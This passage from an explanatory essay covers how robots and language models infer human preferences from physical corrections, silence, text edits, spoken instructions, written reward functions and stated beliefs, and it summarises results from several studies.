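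Adding up the expression over all those paths would take too long while the arm is moving. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate the sum by treating the old path as the best one available. After that, the only part that still depends on the weights is w · [Φ(new path) − Φ(old path)], and the effort penalty drops out. Larger weights could increase this quantity without limit, so the researchers add a prior that holds the weights near their starting values. The best compromise gives the update rule

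w(next) = w(now) + α × [Φ(new path) − Φ(old path)],

where α sets the size of the step. Features that rose gain weight and features that fell lose it. Ana's push lowered the total height of the five points from 2.0 m to 1.6 m. If α is 1 and the weight on height was 0, it becomes −0.4. Height now counts as a cost, so the robot lowers the rest of its path, including parts that Ana never touched.

The approximation loses some information about effort. If a feature changes in proportion to the push, the weight that best explains a given push under the full formula is proportional to λ. The same push is therefore evidence of a stronger preference if the person finds pushing hard, but the update rule does not account for this unless the designer adjusts α.

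Bajcsy and colleagues tested the rule with ten people and a real robot arm, which began by tilting a cup, carrying it too high or carrying it over a laptop. People needed less force and less time to correct the learning robot than one that sprang back to its old path, and the learning robot stayed closer to the intended path. They rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, against 1.7 for the other robot, but found it no more predictable. The test was favourable because the experimenters showed everyone which path to aim for, and each task had only one unknown weight, so the robot could not attribute a push to the wrong feature.

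### One push, several features

Outside such a test, a correction can easily teach the robot a preference the person doesn't have. Because Ana reaches for the arm from her seat, she pulls it towards herself as she pushes it down. If the middle point comes 10 cm closer, the total distance between her and the five points falls by 0.2 m. The weight on height then goes from 0 to −0.4 and the weight on distance from 0 to −0.2, so the robot starts to carry hot coffee close to her body. She has to push the arm again to correct the weight on distance.

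Losey and colleagues address this by assuming that each push is meant to change one feature, and updating only the weight of the feature that changed most. In Ana's case, this gives the correct weights of −0.4 and 0. The rule depends on the features having comparable scales, so they normalise the features first. Otherwise, a robot that measured height in metres and distance in centimetres would almost always update the weight for distance.

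In their simulations, an imprecise person who tended to pull the cup closer had to correct the robot at 5.24 time steps on average when it updated every feature, and at 3.56 when it updated one at a time. With a perfectly precise person, the two rules did equally well. The researchers then had twelve people correct a real arm. When the cup's height and angle both needed correcting, updating one feature at a time brought the learned weights closer to the intended ones. When only the height was wrong, this rule disturbed the angle's weight less but learned the height's weight less well, probably because it left the height's weight unchanged whenever the cup tilted more than it dropped. In both tasks, the rule made fewer updates in the wrong direction and people reported less need to undo changes, but it did not significantly reduce the time or force they used.

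Both rules also treat each push as separate evidence, although a second push may just finish or reverse the first. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) addresses this by interpreting several pushes together.

Another approach is to have people move objects in the scene instead of the robot's arm. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the robot replays the same motion while a person rearranges the scene until the motion is acceptable. If she slides a laptop out from under the arm, the arm's posture and the length of its path stay the same, so neither can explain the edit. In one test, a cup stood next to a laptop and only the laptop mattered. Every program learned a high penalty around the original positions of both objects when it was trained on movements of the arm. With movements of the laptop,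 one program came close to the true penalty, while the others marked too wide an area or failed to connect the penalty with the laptop.

The researchers made these edits themselves, so the test shows that edits to a scene can contain the missing information, but not that people would supply it. Such edits can also be ambiguous, because moving a laptop away from the arm may also move it away from the cup or the edge of the table.

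All of these remedies assume that Ana's reason is on the robot's list of features. If she pushes the arm away because its motor is noisy, and noise is not on the list, the robot attributes the push to some other feature. Tracking uncertainty doesn't solve this. As Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, methods that do so estimate which of their hypotheses is correct, but not whether any of them is. A more cautious robot would first estimate how well its features explain the push, and learn little from it if they explain it badly.

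### A correction as a comparison

Ana may stop pushing when the cup is low enough, even if she would like it lower still. It is therefore safer to treat a correction as showing only that she prefers the new path to the one the robot was about to follow. Fitting the Boltzmann formula to this comparison moves the weights in the same direction as before, but multiplies the step by the probability, under the current weights, that she prefers the original path. That probability is 50% when all the weights are 0. It falls to 12% once the weights imply an 88% chance that she prefers the new path, so the robot learns little from a correction it could have predicted.

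*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) tested several ways to infer where people wanted a robot arm to put an object, using 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised the arm as it picked up and placed objects. Comparing the whole corrected path with the rest of the planned one gave an error of 0.70, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. Comparing the two paths in 30 stages reduced the error to 0.07. Another method ignored the correction itself and assumed only that the robot's motion had been getting steadily worse until the person stepped in. Its error was 0.16, but it best predicted how soon someone would step in, with an average error of 0.9 seconds. Because training used the true targets, these results show that the approach works on new corrections, and largely on new people, but not that corrections alone would have revealed the targets.

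Corrections do not always improve a robot's behavior. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot in three tasks and compared the people's actions with those of a program trained to succeed at each task. The corrections were worse than both the program's actions and the people's own demonstrations, and they did not consistently make success more likely. But this comparison measures only success at the task. Someone who makes the robot grasp an object from the left instead of the right may be making a mistake, or may care about something the measure leaves out.

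### Switching the machine off

Ana could switch the arm off instead of guiding it. Jeon and colleagues' general model treats this as a choice between stopping the robot where it is and letting it continue. If β is 1, a stopped robot is worth 0 to her, and continuing is worth either −2 or 2, then one press of the off switch multiplies the odds that continuing was bad by about 7.4, the same factor as one of her answers on the phone.

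A press shows only that continuing seemed worse than stopping, not whether the trouble was the height, the laptop or the noise. If a stopped arm would block her door, which is worth −3 to her, she may let the robot continue even though she dislikes what it is doing. She can also judge only what she expects the robot to do. *MILE* (2025), a model of interventions by Korkmaz and Bıyık, includes this expectation explicitly, because people usually have to step in before they see the robot's next action.

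### What silence can show

If stepping in is a choice, so is not stepping in. In *MILE*, the chance that someone intervenes depends on how much better her own action would be than the one she expects from the robot, and on a cost c that reflects the effort. In Boltzmann form, with g for the improvement she expects and β at 1,

P(intervene) = exp(g − c) / [1 + exp(g − c)].

Suppose an observer wants to know whether the robot's motion suits Ana (g = 0) or whether she could improve it by 2. The table shows how likely she is to do nothing in each case. The last column is the first probability divided by the second, which is the factor by which her doing nothing once raises the odds that the motion suits her.

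| Situation | Silence if the motion suits her | Silence if she could improve it by 2 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervening is free | 50% | 12% | 4.2 |
| Intervening costs 2 | 88% | 50% | 1.8 |
| It costs 2 and she looks away half the time | 94% | 75% | 1.3 |

Silence is therefore evidence of approval, but weaker evidence if correcting takes effort or the person may not be paying attention. Repeated silence may not make up for this. If Ana's attention lapses at random, ten silences in the third row raise the odds that she approves almost tenfold. If there is instead an even chance that she left the room at the start, they raise the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

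People also differ in what they mean by silence. Silence signals approval from someone who trains a dog only by scolding it, but not from someone who only gives treats. Taylor, Littman and colleagues found that human trainers use different strategies, and that a program can learn significantly faster if it interprets a trainer's silence correctly.

An experiment on supervision gives further reason for caution about treating silence as approval. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people watch a robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes 64 times. Without correction, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of trials for half the participants and in 25% for the rest. People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the bad robot and to give the good one unnecessary corrections. The researchers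 had expected them to trust the good robot too much and miss its mistakes. Silence was therefore weaker evidence of approval for the robot that made more mistakes. People may have become tired or given up, because the bad robot needed correcting three times as often and never learned from corrections, although the researchers had said it would.

People may also stay silent because they are giving a robot time to solve a problem, as some supervisors of a navigating robot reported in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026). Teegavarapu and colleagues similarly found that people tended to intervene after progress had stalled for a while, whereas the quality of the robot's latest action was nearly the same whether or not they intervened. An observer who treats each moment of silence as approval of the latest action will therefore count many of the actions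 that led to the stall as approved. A simulated supervisor based on this pattern of delayed intervention produced the same ranking of six learning algorithms as real users did, although the researchers had tuned it on data from real people.

The timing of an intervention does not always add much information to the intervention itself. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) found that several features of the robot's motion together predicted the timing of people's interventions more accurately than a Boltzmann model based on optimality alone. But timing added little information about the task beyond what the correction's end point provided, possibly because the task was so simple.

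### Edits to a draft

The same reasoning applies to text. If Ana edits an email a language model drafted for her, the draft is the old path and her version is the new one. The features are things like length and tone, and there is no push to spread because she produces the whole new version herself. One edit can still change several features. If she removes an apology while shortening the email, the update rule lowers the weight on both length and apologies.

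A program can learn from a user's edit to its draft by preferring her version to the original, by imitating her version, or by treating the amount of editing as a penalty. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) combines all three. In its experiments, the language model Llama 3.1 8B wrote drafts and a larger one, Qwen 3 32B, played the user. The simulated user had a hidden list of wants, such as a structured text with a professional greeting, that varied with the type of article. A "strong" user edited the draft to satisfy every want, while a "weak" user edited for only a few. The weak user is probably closer to a busy person, so a program shouldn't assume that someone likes everything she leaves alone.

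How much a user edits a text is a crude measure of their dissatisfaction with it. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) illustrates this with three descriptions of a hot dog, two haiku and one plain sentence. Both haiku scored 2 for fit with the user's preferences, and the sentence scored −2. Yet turning the first haiku into the second took 17 changes, while turning it into the sentence took 16.

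Drafts also influence the people who edit them. In another example from the same paper, a simulated user wanted a text for young children and received a draft in question-and-answer form. The user made the language suitable for children but kept the format, which was not among its preferences. A program that learned from the finished text would wrongly infer that this user likes the question-and-answer format.

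Some systems limit which changes count as evidence. *DoubleAgents* (2025), an assistant that drafts plans and emails for coordinating people, uses a language model to summarise each edit and its context. For emails, it learns only from changes of format and style, so a corrected date does not become a preference. Users' edits to plans are harder to interpret. In one sample summary, the user removes Tracy and Jack from a list of people to contact and keeps Tanya and Adam, both faculty members. The user may want to contact only faculty, or may know that Tracy and Jack are away that week.

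## Instructions, descriptions and written goals

Ana can also tell the robot what she wants. When she pushed its arm down, she pulled it towards herself as well, and the robot had to guess which change she meant. If she had said "carry it lower", the robot would have known she meant the height.

Jeon and colleagues ground a sentence in all the trajectories consistent with it, usually treating each as equally likely, and score the sentence by the trajectories' average reward. The choice set is everything the speaker could have said, and the Boltzmann formula gives the probability that she picks each sentence.

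### Literal and pragmatic readings

Suppose Ana tells a robot "Do not go into the water" and it stands still. On a *literal* reading, which considers only what the words mean, standing still is as good as any other way of staying dry. But Jeon and colleagues, who give this example, point out that if Ana had wanted the robot to do nothing, she would have said so. A *pragmatic* reading takes into account what the speaker could have said instead.

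The standard mathematical model of pragmatic reading is *rational speech acts*. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, set it out in three steps:

- literal listener: L₀(w | u) is proportional to 1 if the utterance u is true of w, and to 0 otherwise;
- speaker: S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(β × U(u, w));
- pragmatic listener: L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) × P(w).

Here w is what the listener wants to know, P(w) is its prior probability, and U is how useful the utterance is to the speaker. In most versions the speaker wants to inform, so U is the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener gives to the truth. This explains why "I ate some of the cookies" suggests that a few are left. If there were three cookies and the speaker ate them all, "some" would give the literal listener a one-in-three chance of guessing the right number, while "all" would make the number certain.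 With β at 1, the speaker would then say "some" only 25% of the time.

Jeon and colleagues' model has the same structure, with w as the reward function and U as the average reward. Suppose Ana's robot is beside a pond and can stay where it is, walk round to the far bank or wade across. If she wants it on the far bank, staying, walking and wading are worth 0, 2 and −2 to her. If she wants it to stay, they are worth 2, 0 and −2. The table gives the average reward for each of three things she could say and, in brackets, the chance that she says it when β is 1.

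| Utterance | What it allows | If she wants the robot across | If she wants it to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stay there" | Staying | 0 (21%) | 2 (71%) |
| "Do not go into the water" | Staying, walking round | 1 (58%) | 1 (26%) |
| "Go to the far bank" | Walking round, wading | 0 (21%) | −1 (4%) |

"Do not go into the water" has an average reward of 1 in both cases, so the robot can't infer what Ana wants from that score alone. It can infer it from what else she could have said, because a better sentence was available if she had wanted it to stay. A robot that began with even odds now assigns a 69% probability to her wanting it across, and it walks round the pond. With β at 3, the probability is 95%.

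The inference can fail if the robot's list of alternatives is incomplete. If the list doesn't include "Stay there", the robot calculates that Ana is more likely to mention the water when she wants it to stay (88%) than when she wants it to cross (73%). It then puts the chance that she wants it to stay at 55% and stands still, which pragmatic reading was supposed to prevent.

### Instructions and descriptions

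"Carry it lower" is an *instruction*, which tells the listener what to do now. Ana could instead give a *description* of what matters to her, such as "I don't like hot drinks near my laptop". Sumers and colleagues used a mushroom-picking game to study when each is more useful. The game has nine kinds of mushroom, each worth the sum of the values of its features, such as being green or spotted. A speaker who knows these values makes one remark to a listener, who then visits one or more patches and picks one of the three mushrooms in each.

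An instruction names a mushroom. The literal listener picks it if it is there and otherwise picks at random. A description gives the value of one feature, which the listener uses to estimate what every mushroom is worth. If the listener will visit H patches, of which the speaker can see only the first, the usefulness of a remark is

U = (1/H) × reward in the first patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in a later patch.

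Suppose an instruction earns 2 in the first patch and 0.5 in an average later one, while a description earns 1.5 in the first and 1 in an average later one. The instruction is better for a single patch, the two are equal for two patches, and the description is better for any longer trip. Instructions earn little in later patches because a given kind of mushroom appears in only a third of the possible patches.

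In one simulation, a speaker planning for a short trip pointed the listener to the spotted red mushroom in the first patch. For a longer trip, the speaker warned that blue was bad, and for the longest it gave the value of green, which made no difference in the first patch but mattered most overall. Descriptions did almost as well as instructions even for a single patch, but only because one feature is often enough to single out the best of three mushrooms. Instructions have a larger advantage when there are more mushrooms to choose from.

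To test whether people talk this way, the researchers had 99 people act as guides for 28 tourists each. Every tourist was about to visit one patch that the guide could see and zero, one or three that the guide could not see. Guides chose what to say from nine instructions and 16 descriptions. They favoured instructions for tourists visiting a single patch and descriptions for those visiting more, and 96 of the 99 guides used both.

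The researchers then gave the 2,772 remarks to several simulated listeners. A pragmatic listener infers which values would have led the guide to choose a remark, and the answer depends on how many patches the guide had in mind. One version was given this number. Another inferred it along with the values, since an instruction suggests that the guide was thinking of the present patch and a description suggests that the guide was thinking further ahead. Each listener made 25 picks, also learning from its own experience. Regret is the reward it lost compared with always picking the best mushroom.

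| Listener | Average reward in later patches | Regret after 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| Hears nothing | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, knows the number of patches | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the number of patches | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Listeners that assumed one patch or four earned less in later patches than the one that inferred the number. A listener who knew all the values would average 1.75, more than these listeners earned from a single remark. Oddly, inferring the number of patches worked slightly better than knowing it. The researchers attribute this to guides not following the theory exactly, which gave an advantage to a listener with some doubt about them.

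Guides were also more honest than the theory predicted. A speaker who cares only about the listener's reward will exaggerate if this helps, for example by claiming that spots are worth 2 when they are worth 1, but the guides regularly preferred the true description. Sumers and colleagues conclude that a listener could safely infer more from descriptions than their listener did. Indeed, most of that listener's advantage over the literal listener came from instructions. However, the guides could not be vague, because they chose from menus of options whose meanings the researchers had fixed in advance.

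### What the choice of words reveals

When people speak freely, they often give an instruction and describe their preferences in the same sentence. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone booking a flight who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight". If that flight is also the most expensive, a program that considers only which flight she wants may infer that she likes JetBlue, high prices or both. But she named the airline when she could have called it the expensive flight, which suggests that the airline matters to her and that she may still prefer cheap flights when other things are equal.

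Their model of the speaker combines two reasons for choosing words:

P(words) = α × P(words | she is pointing out a flight) + (1 − α) × P(words | she is describing what she likes).

The number α measures how nearsighted the speaker is. At α = 1, her words reveal her reward function only by indicating which flight she wants, while at α = 0 they describe her tastes regardless of the flights on offer. The researchers set α to 0.5.

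They tested the model on 2,568 remarks from 813 games between pairs of online workers. One player, the user, saw a reward function that was hidden from the other and gave weights to eight features of a flight, such as airline and price. The other player, the assistant, had to book the best of three flights for the user. Both earned more if the assistant could choose correctly in later rounds without asking for help, so the user had a reason to say things that would stay useful. Some users said barely enough to identify a flight ("i like the flight that is $64"), while others listed airlines they would never fly with.

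The researchers then gave each version of the model 1,000 new sets of three flights and measured how often it picked the right one. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

| What the model learns from | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Only which flight the words point to | 52.8% |
| Only the words as a description of tastes | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |
| Perfect knowledge of three random features | 60.2% |

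The user's words were more informative early in a game, because people tend to mention the features they care about most. Their choices of flight helped more in later rounds, because people kept mentioning the same features, while each new choice gave some information about all eight features, including those nobody had mentioned.

Combining the two improved on the description alone by only 1.3 percentage points. One reason is that α is fixed, so the model assumes every remark is equally nearsighted. A hypothetical model that always used the better reading reached 62.9%. The test also used the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the players had understood each other best, so a booking service's customers would probably be less clear.

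### A written reward function as a statement

Programmers state goals too, by writing reward functions. A robot normally treats this function as the definition of what it should do. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot instead treat the function as evidence about what the programmer wanted, and trust it only in the situations she had in mind when she wrote it.

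In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her training maps contain only grass, dirt and the target, so she gives the reward function no penalty for lava. As a result, the robot drives into lava when it encounters some on a new map.

To interpret the function instead of just following it, the robot needs a choice set and a grounding. The choice set is all the reward functions she could have written. Each one stands for whatever the robot would do *on the training maps* if it followed that function. The usual formula then gives

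P(written function | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour it produces in training).

Suppose each step has a reward of −1, and that before reading her function the robot thinks a square of lava is equally likely to be worth 0, −10 or +10 to her. Since the training maps have no lava, her function produces equally good behaviour in all three cases. The function is therefore equally probable in each case, so reading it doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava.

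Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot safe. Suppose it can reach the target in three steps across one square of lava or in seven steps around it. If lava is worth 0 on average, the short route has an expected reward of −3 and the detour −7, so a robot that maximises expected reward still drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make their robot choose the route with the best worst case. It takes the detour, whose worst case is −7, compared with −13 for the short route. But a robot this cautious would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

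The same formula explains why we can infer a lot from Ana not saying "Stay there" but little from the programmer not mentioning lava. If Ana had wanted the robot to stay, "Stay there" would have scored higher than what she said, so her not saying it is evidence that she wanted something else. A penalty for lava would have changed nothing on the training maps, so the programmer had no reason to write one even if she hated lava.

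The same reasoning can keep a robot from satisfying a goal in an unintended way. In another test, two sensors always agreed about the terrain in training, so a function that relied on one was as probable as a function that relied on the other. On the new map, one sensor registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. A robot that followed the written function literally could head for the lava, while the cautious robot went to the square that both sensors identified as the target.

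In these simulations, robots that interpreted the written function entered lava less often than those that followed it literally, even when they had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw measurements of each square. They did worse when the function depended on a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target before the robot could reason about it. No human designers took part. The model also assumes that a designer's errors are independent, so it doesn't cover someone who makes the same mistake every time.

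Calculating the formula exactly is impractical, because the robot would have to plan its behaviour for every function the programmer could have written. In one approximation, the robot works out what it would have done in training under the written function, pretends that someone demonstrated this behaviour β times, and learns from those demonstrations. Under this approximation, a written goal gives the robot about as much information as a batch of demonstrations in the same environment, and leaves the same questions open, such as what the programmer wants in places where she never pictured the robot.

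As with actions, one remedy is to use more environments. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward function for each training environment, and the robot treats these functions as independent evidence about one true reward. For example, she could write one function for a map with grass and another for a map with lava, without finding numbers that work on both. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the assumption that the designer chooses well for the training environment, but puts few limits on the form of the true reward. The robot needs only a prior over possible rewards and a way to approximate the update to it.

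### Language models as the source of grounding

All of this assumes that the robot can determine which trajectories a sentence allows, and Jeon and colleagues call learning to do this a key difficulty. Sumers and colleagues avoided it by using menus. Lin and colleagues trained a program on remarks from their own game, but it still picked out the wrong flight about a quarter of the time. Large language models can now interpret ordinary sentences about laptops and coffee without special training.

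*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses an instruction to decide which parts of a demonstration matter. Suppose Ana guides a robot arm so that it carries a mug in a curve around her laptop. She may care about the laptop, about the distance from her own body or about neither, and a program with few demonstrations can easily infer the wrong preference. If she adds "Stay away from the laptop", the language model GPT-4o reads the sentence along with a list of the 19 numbers that describe the scene. It then produces a *mask*, which marks the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop as relevant and the rest as irrelevant.

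The simplest way to use a mask is to set every irrelevant number to zero, but then a mistake by the language model deletes something the robot needs. Hwang and colleagues instead train the reward function to minimise

error on the demonstrations + λ × change in reward when irrelevant numbers change at random.

The second term penalizes the program for relying on Ana's position, but doesn't forbid it. If the demonstrations can't be explained without that number, the program can still use it, with a penalty set by λ. In simulations, this version tolerated the language model's mistakes, while the version that zeroed the numbers did poorly. A program that received the same sentences but had no masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well.

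Masks don't help if the sentence itself is unclear. Ana may say only "Stay away", which could refer to the laptop, the table or herself, but her demonstration can clarify what she meant. Another language model, GPT-5, receives the sentence, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points, and must explain why the two paths differ. If the demonstrated path swings wide of the laptop but passes as close to Ana as the shortest path does, she probably meant the laptop. This is pragmatic reasoning about an action, since it interprets what Ana did by comparing it with the shortest path, which she could have taken instead.

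Hwang and colleagues tested this on instructions with a missing object ("Stay close") or a missing relation ("Table"). The language model's suggestions included the right completion 76.4% of the time. With three objects and two relations to choose from, guessing would succeed less than half the time. The clarified sentences also led to better masks. The share of marked numbers that were relevant rose from 53% to 71%, although the share of relevant numbers that the model found fell from 91% to 88%. For instructions that were clear from the start, these shares were 79% and 100%.

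In the simulations, a program generated each instruction from the true reward function, so nobody misdescribed what they wanted. Two experts following assigned preferences also provided 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm. When paths were chosen by the learned reward function, the loss from picking a worse path was 44.8% lower with the language model's masks than without masks, and 59.4% lower with perfect masks. Better masks could therefore still improve the result noticeably.

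### Adding what the robot never considered

A mask can only select from features the robot already measures, so it doesn't help when Ana pushes the arm away because of its noisy motor. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, a system in which a spoken correction changes the robot's list of features.

Suppose the robot's list of features includes the distance to a wooden bowl, and someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX uses a language model to make up to three edits, in a fixed order. It first *adds* the distance to the laptop, and the model writes the code to measure it. It then *generalizes* this feature from the laptop to all electronic devices, because the speaker probably wants to protect them from spills too. Finally, it *masks* the distance to the bowl, which is irrelevant to the complaint. The robot then learns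 from demonstrations how much weight to give each feature.

The researchers compared FLEX with a system that could only add features, one that could only remove them from a long list, and one that asked the language model for a whole new list at once. They used seven simple navigation tasks that needed different combinations of edits, and scored each result from 0 for the worst possible route to 1 for the best.

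| System | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Adds only | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Removes only | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| New list at once | 0.64 | 0.99 |

The restricted systems unsurprisingly failed on tasks designed to need the edits they lacked. The unrestricted request's erratic performance is a more useful result, since it scored lowest on the easiest kind of task, where one feature was missing. In a further study, 12 people typed corrections to a simulated arm over five rounds. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both restricted systems for understanding what they meant. However, the researchers had assigned the participants' preferences, and these were widely shared ones, such as keeping coffee away from electronics.

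According to the paper, FLEX fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. If Ana wants the coffee kept away from her laptop because her cat sleeps on it, extending her request to phones and calculators would be a mistake, even if it looks sensible. FLEX also ignores information about weights in a sentence. If Ana says "Stay even further away from the laptop", the laptop is already on the list, so her correction has no effect until she provides another demonstration.

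### The language model's picture of people

When FLEX extends "laptop" to "electronics", the language model supplies both the meaning of the word and an assumption about why people say such things. The researchers start from a formula that multiplies the probability of the correction under each possible list of features by a prior that treats all lists as equally likely. Instead of calculating this, they prompt the language model for the best list directly, so the prior actually used is whatever the model learned in training, which nobody has written down.

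In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared language models' predictions with a large set of real human decisions. They found that the models expected people to follow expected value theory more closely than people do. Under this theory, a person multiplies each payoff by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. The models they tested included GPT-4o, which makes the masks in *Masked IRL* and the edits in FLEX.

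People make a similar mistake about one another. When Liu and colleagues asked models what could be inferred from someone's choices, the models' answers correlated highly with those of human judges. The models seem to have learned how people expect others to act rather than how people actually act.

This may be an advantage for interpreting speech. Ana chooses her words for listeners with ordinary expectations, so a listener who shares those expectations will usually understand what she means, even if they are wrong about how she behaves. It is more of a problem when the language model must explain her actions, as it does in *Masked IRL* when it compares a demonstration with the shortest path. If her hand slips near the table, a model that assumes people act competently may infer that she wanted to avoid the table. It may also treat ten years of choosing cake as evidence that she wants cake,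 and overlook the possibility that she gives in to temptation at the counter.

Newer models may differ. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of language models on psychology and economics experiments designed to reveal human biases. More advanced or larger models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but the advanced large models often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. Telling the models to decide rationally reduced their biases. These results concern the models' own choices, though, and a model can choose as people do without predicting people well.

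A designer who can't inspect the model's assumptions can at least reduce the need for them by providing more information. If Ana mentions the cat, the language model no longer has to infer why she wants the coffee kept away from her laptop, and it has no reason to extend her request to her phone.

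## What the person believes

People act on what they believe as well as on what they want. In the third account of Ana (H3), she takes cake because she thinks the canteen's fruit is spoiled, and an observer who doesn't know this will conclude that she dislikes fruit. H3 makes her certain of her mistake. More often people are unsure, and the usual model then has them weight each possible outcome by how likely they think it is. If Ana throws spoiled fruit away, so that it is worth 0 to her, then

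expected reward of fruit = (her probability that it is fresh) × (what fresh fruit is worth to her).

A low probability and a low value have the same effect on this product. Suppose cake is worth 3 to her and β is 1.

| Her probability that the fruit is fresh | What fresh fruit is worth to her | Expected reward of fruit | How often she takes cake | How often she would take cake if sure the fruit was fresh |
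|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 1 | 88% | 27% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1 | 88% | 85% |

Any other pair with a product of 1 would fit her choices equally well. An unknown β causes a similar problem, but changing β to another positive value never changes which dessert she likes better. Here the first Ana prefers fresh fruit to cake and the second doesn't, so a cook should buy better fruit for the first and more cake for the second.

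### The case for asking

Economists have usually avoided this problem by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people know the true probabilities, so only their values need to be inferred. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) argues that economists should ask people for their probabilities instead.

One of his illustrations is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of some money. If the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that they value fairness. Manski calculates what six types of proposer would offer. The selfish types maximise their own expected payoff, while the fair types maximise the expected product of the two payoffs. If there is $12 to share, they make these offers:

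| How the proposer thinks the chance of acceptance changes | Selfish | Fair |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 100% as the offer rises from nothing to half | $3 | $6 |
| From 0% to 100% as the offer rises from nothing to half | $6 | $6 |
| From 0% to 100% as the offer rises from nothing to everything | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six types offer half. The selfish proposer in the last row does so because he expects a lower offer to fail too often. Offering $6 gives him an even chance of keeping $6, worth $3 on average. Offering $4 gives him a one-in-three chance of keeping $8, worth about $2.67.

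Assuming rational expectations would rule out some of these types, but Manski finds the assumption implausible for many real decisions. A teenager deciding whether to go to college would have to know how much a degree will raise her earnings, and labour economists still disagree about this. She faces the same obstacle they do, because she can see what her cousin earns with a degree but not what he would have earned without one.

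A wrong assumption about what people believe can lead to a badly wrong conclusion about what they want. Manski showed this with a simple model of schooling. If a researcher wrongly assumes that young people take their own ability into account when they predict the financial returns to schooling, that mistake alone may lead the researcher to conclude that they don't care about those returns.

Many economists have held that researchers should believe what people do, not what they say. Manski looked for evidence supporting this rule and found little. He recommends asking people to state how likely something is as a percentage instead of with phrases like "fairly likely", because people understand such phrases differently and researchers can check percentages against one another. The surveys he reviews suggest that people answer these questions as willingly as ordinary questions about attitudes.

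People's estimates of their own risks are sometimes accurate. American workers surveyed in 1994 put their chance of having no health insurance a year later at about 15% on average, close to the uninsured share of a new sample in 1995. But they put their chance of being burgled at 16 to 17%, when the actual rate was 3 to 5%. In another survey, 15- and 16-year-olds put their chance of dying before age 20 at 20% on average, about fifty times the historical rate.

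People's reports of their beliefs can help an observer infer what they want even when those beliefs are wrong, as long as the reports match the beliefs they act on. If someone buys an expensive lock because she overestimates the risk of burglary, the observer needs to know her estimate, not the true risk.

### Beliefs about contraception

In *Pill, Patch, or Shot?*, Delavande (2008) used this approach to study how women choose a method of birth control. She combined the women's reported probabilities with their choices, and found that effectiveness, protection against sexually transmitted diseases and a partner's disapproval were among the most important factors. Nearly all the women in her analysis already used modern contraception, so we can learn little from it about why others use none.

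Miller, de Paula and Valente (2025), in *Subjective Expectations and Demand for Contraception*, analysed answers from 584 women in southern Mozambique who had a husband or partner and did not want a child within the next two years. Even so, 30% of them used no contraception.

Each woman stated probabilities by picking from 20 dried beans, each standing for 5%. To practise, she gave her chance of becoming pregnant within one year and within five years. Fewer than 8% of the women at first gave the higher figure for the shorter period. For every contraceptive method she had heard of, and for using none, she then gave her chance of becoming pregnant within a year, catching a disease, having side effects, having her partner's approval and being able to hide the method from him. She also said what she expected each method to cost.

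The model uses these reports to calculate what each method is worth to her. In simplified form,

value of a method = Σ (her chance of each outcome) × (what that outcome is worth) − a × (expected cost) + fixed appeal of the method + random term.

The model assumes that each woman chooses the option with the highest value. The random term makes her choices follow a variant of the Boltzmann formula that allows for similarities between methods. Since the survey supplies the probabilities, the researchers can use the women's choices to estimate how much they value each outcome and how much cost matters (a). This works because beliefs vary widely, even among women of the same age. If women who expect their partners to approve of injections use them more often than otherwise similar women who don't, approval probably matters to them. In the version the researchers prefer, a woman's risk of pregnancy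 without contraception enters separately, as one of her personal characteristics.

On average, the women put the risk of pregnancy within a year without contraception at 78%. The World Health Organization's figure is 85%, and 40% of the women underestimated the risk. If a woman who underestimates it uses no contraception, an observer who assumes she knows the official figure will think she minds pregnancy less than she does. The women were much further off about implants, putting the risk of pregnancy with one at 25% when it is 1% or less.

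The researchers then used the fitted model to predict how various changes would affect contraceptive use.

| Change | Predicted rise in use (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Women expect their partners to approve of every method | 7.5 |
| Women stop underestimating the risk without contraception | 2.7 |
| Partners want the same family size and timing as the women | 2.4 |
| Methods cost nothing and are always available without a wait | 1.1 |
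| New methods have no side effects | 0.3 |
| Women know how well contraceptives work | Negligible |

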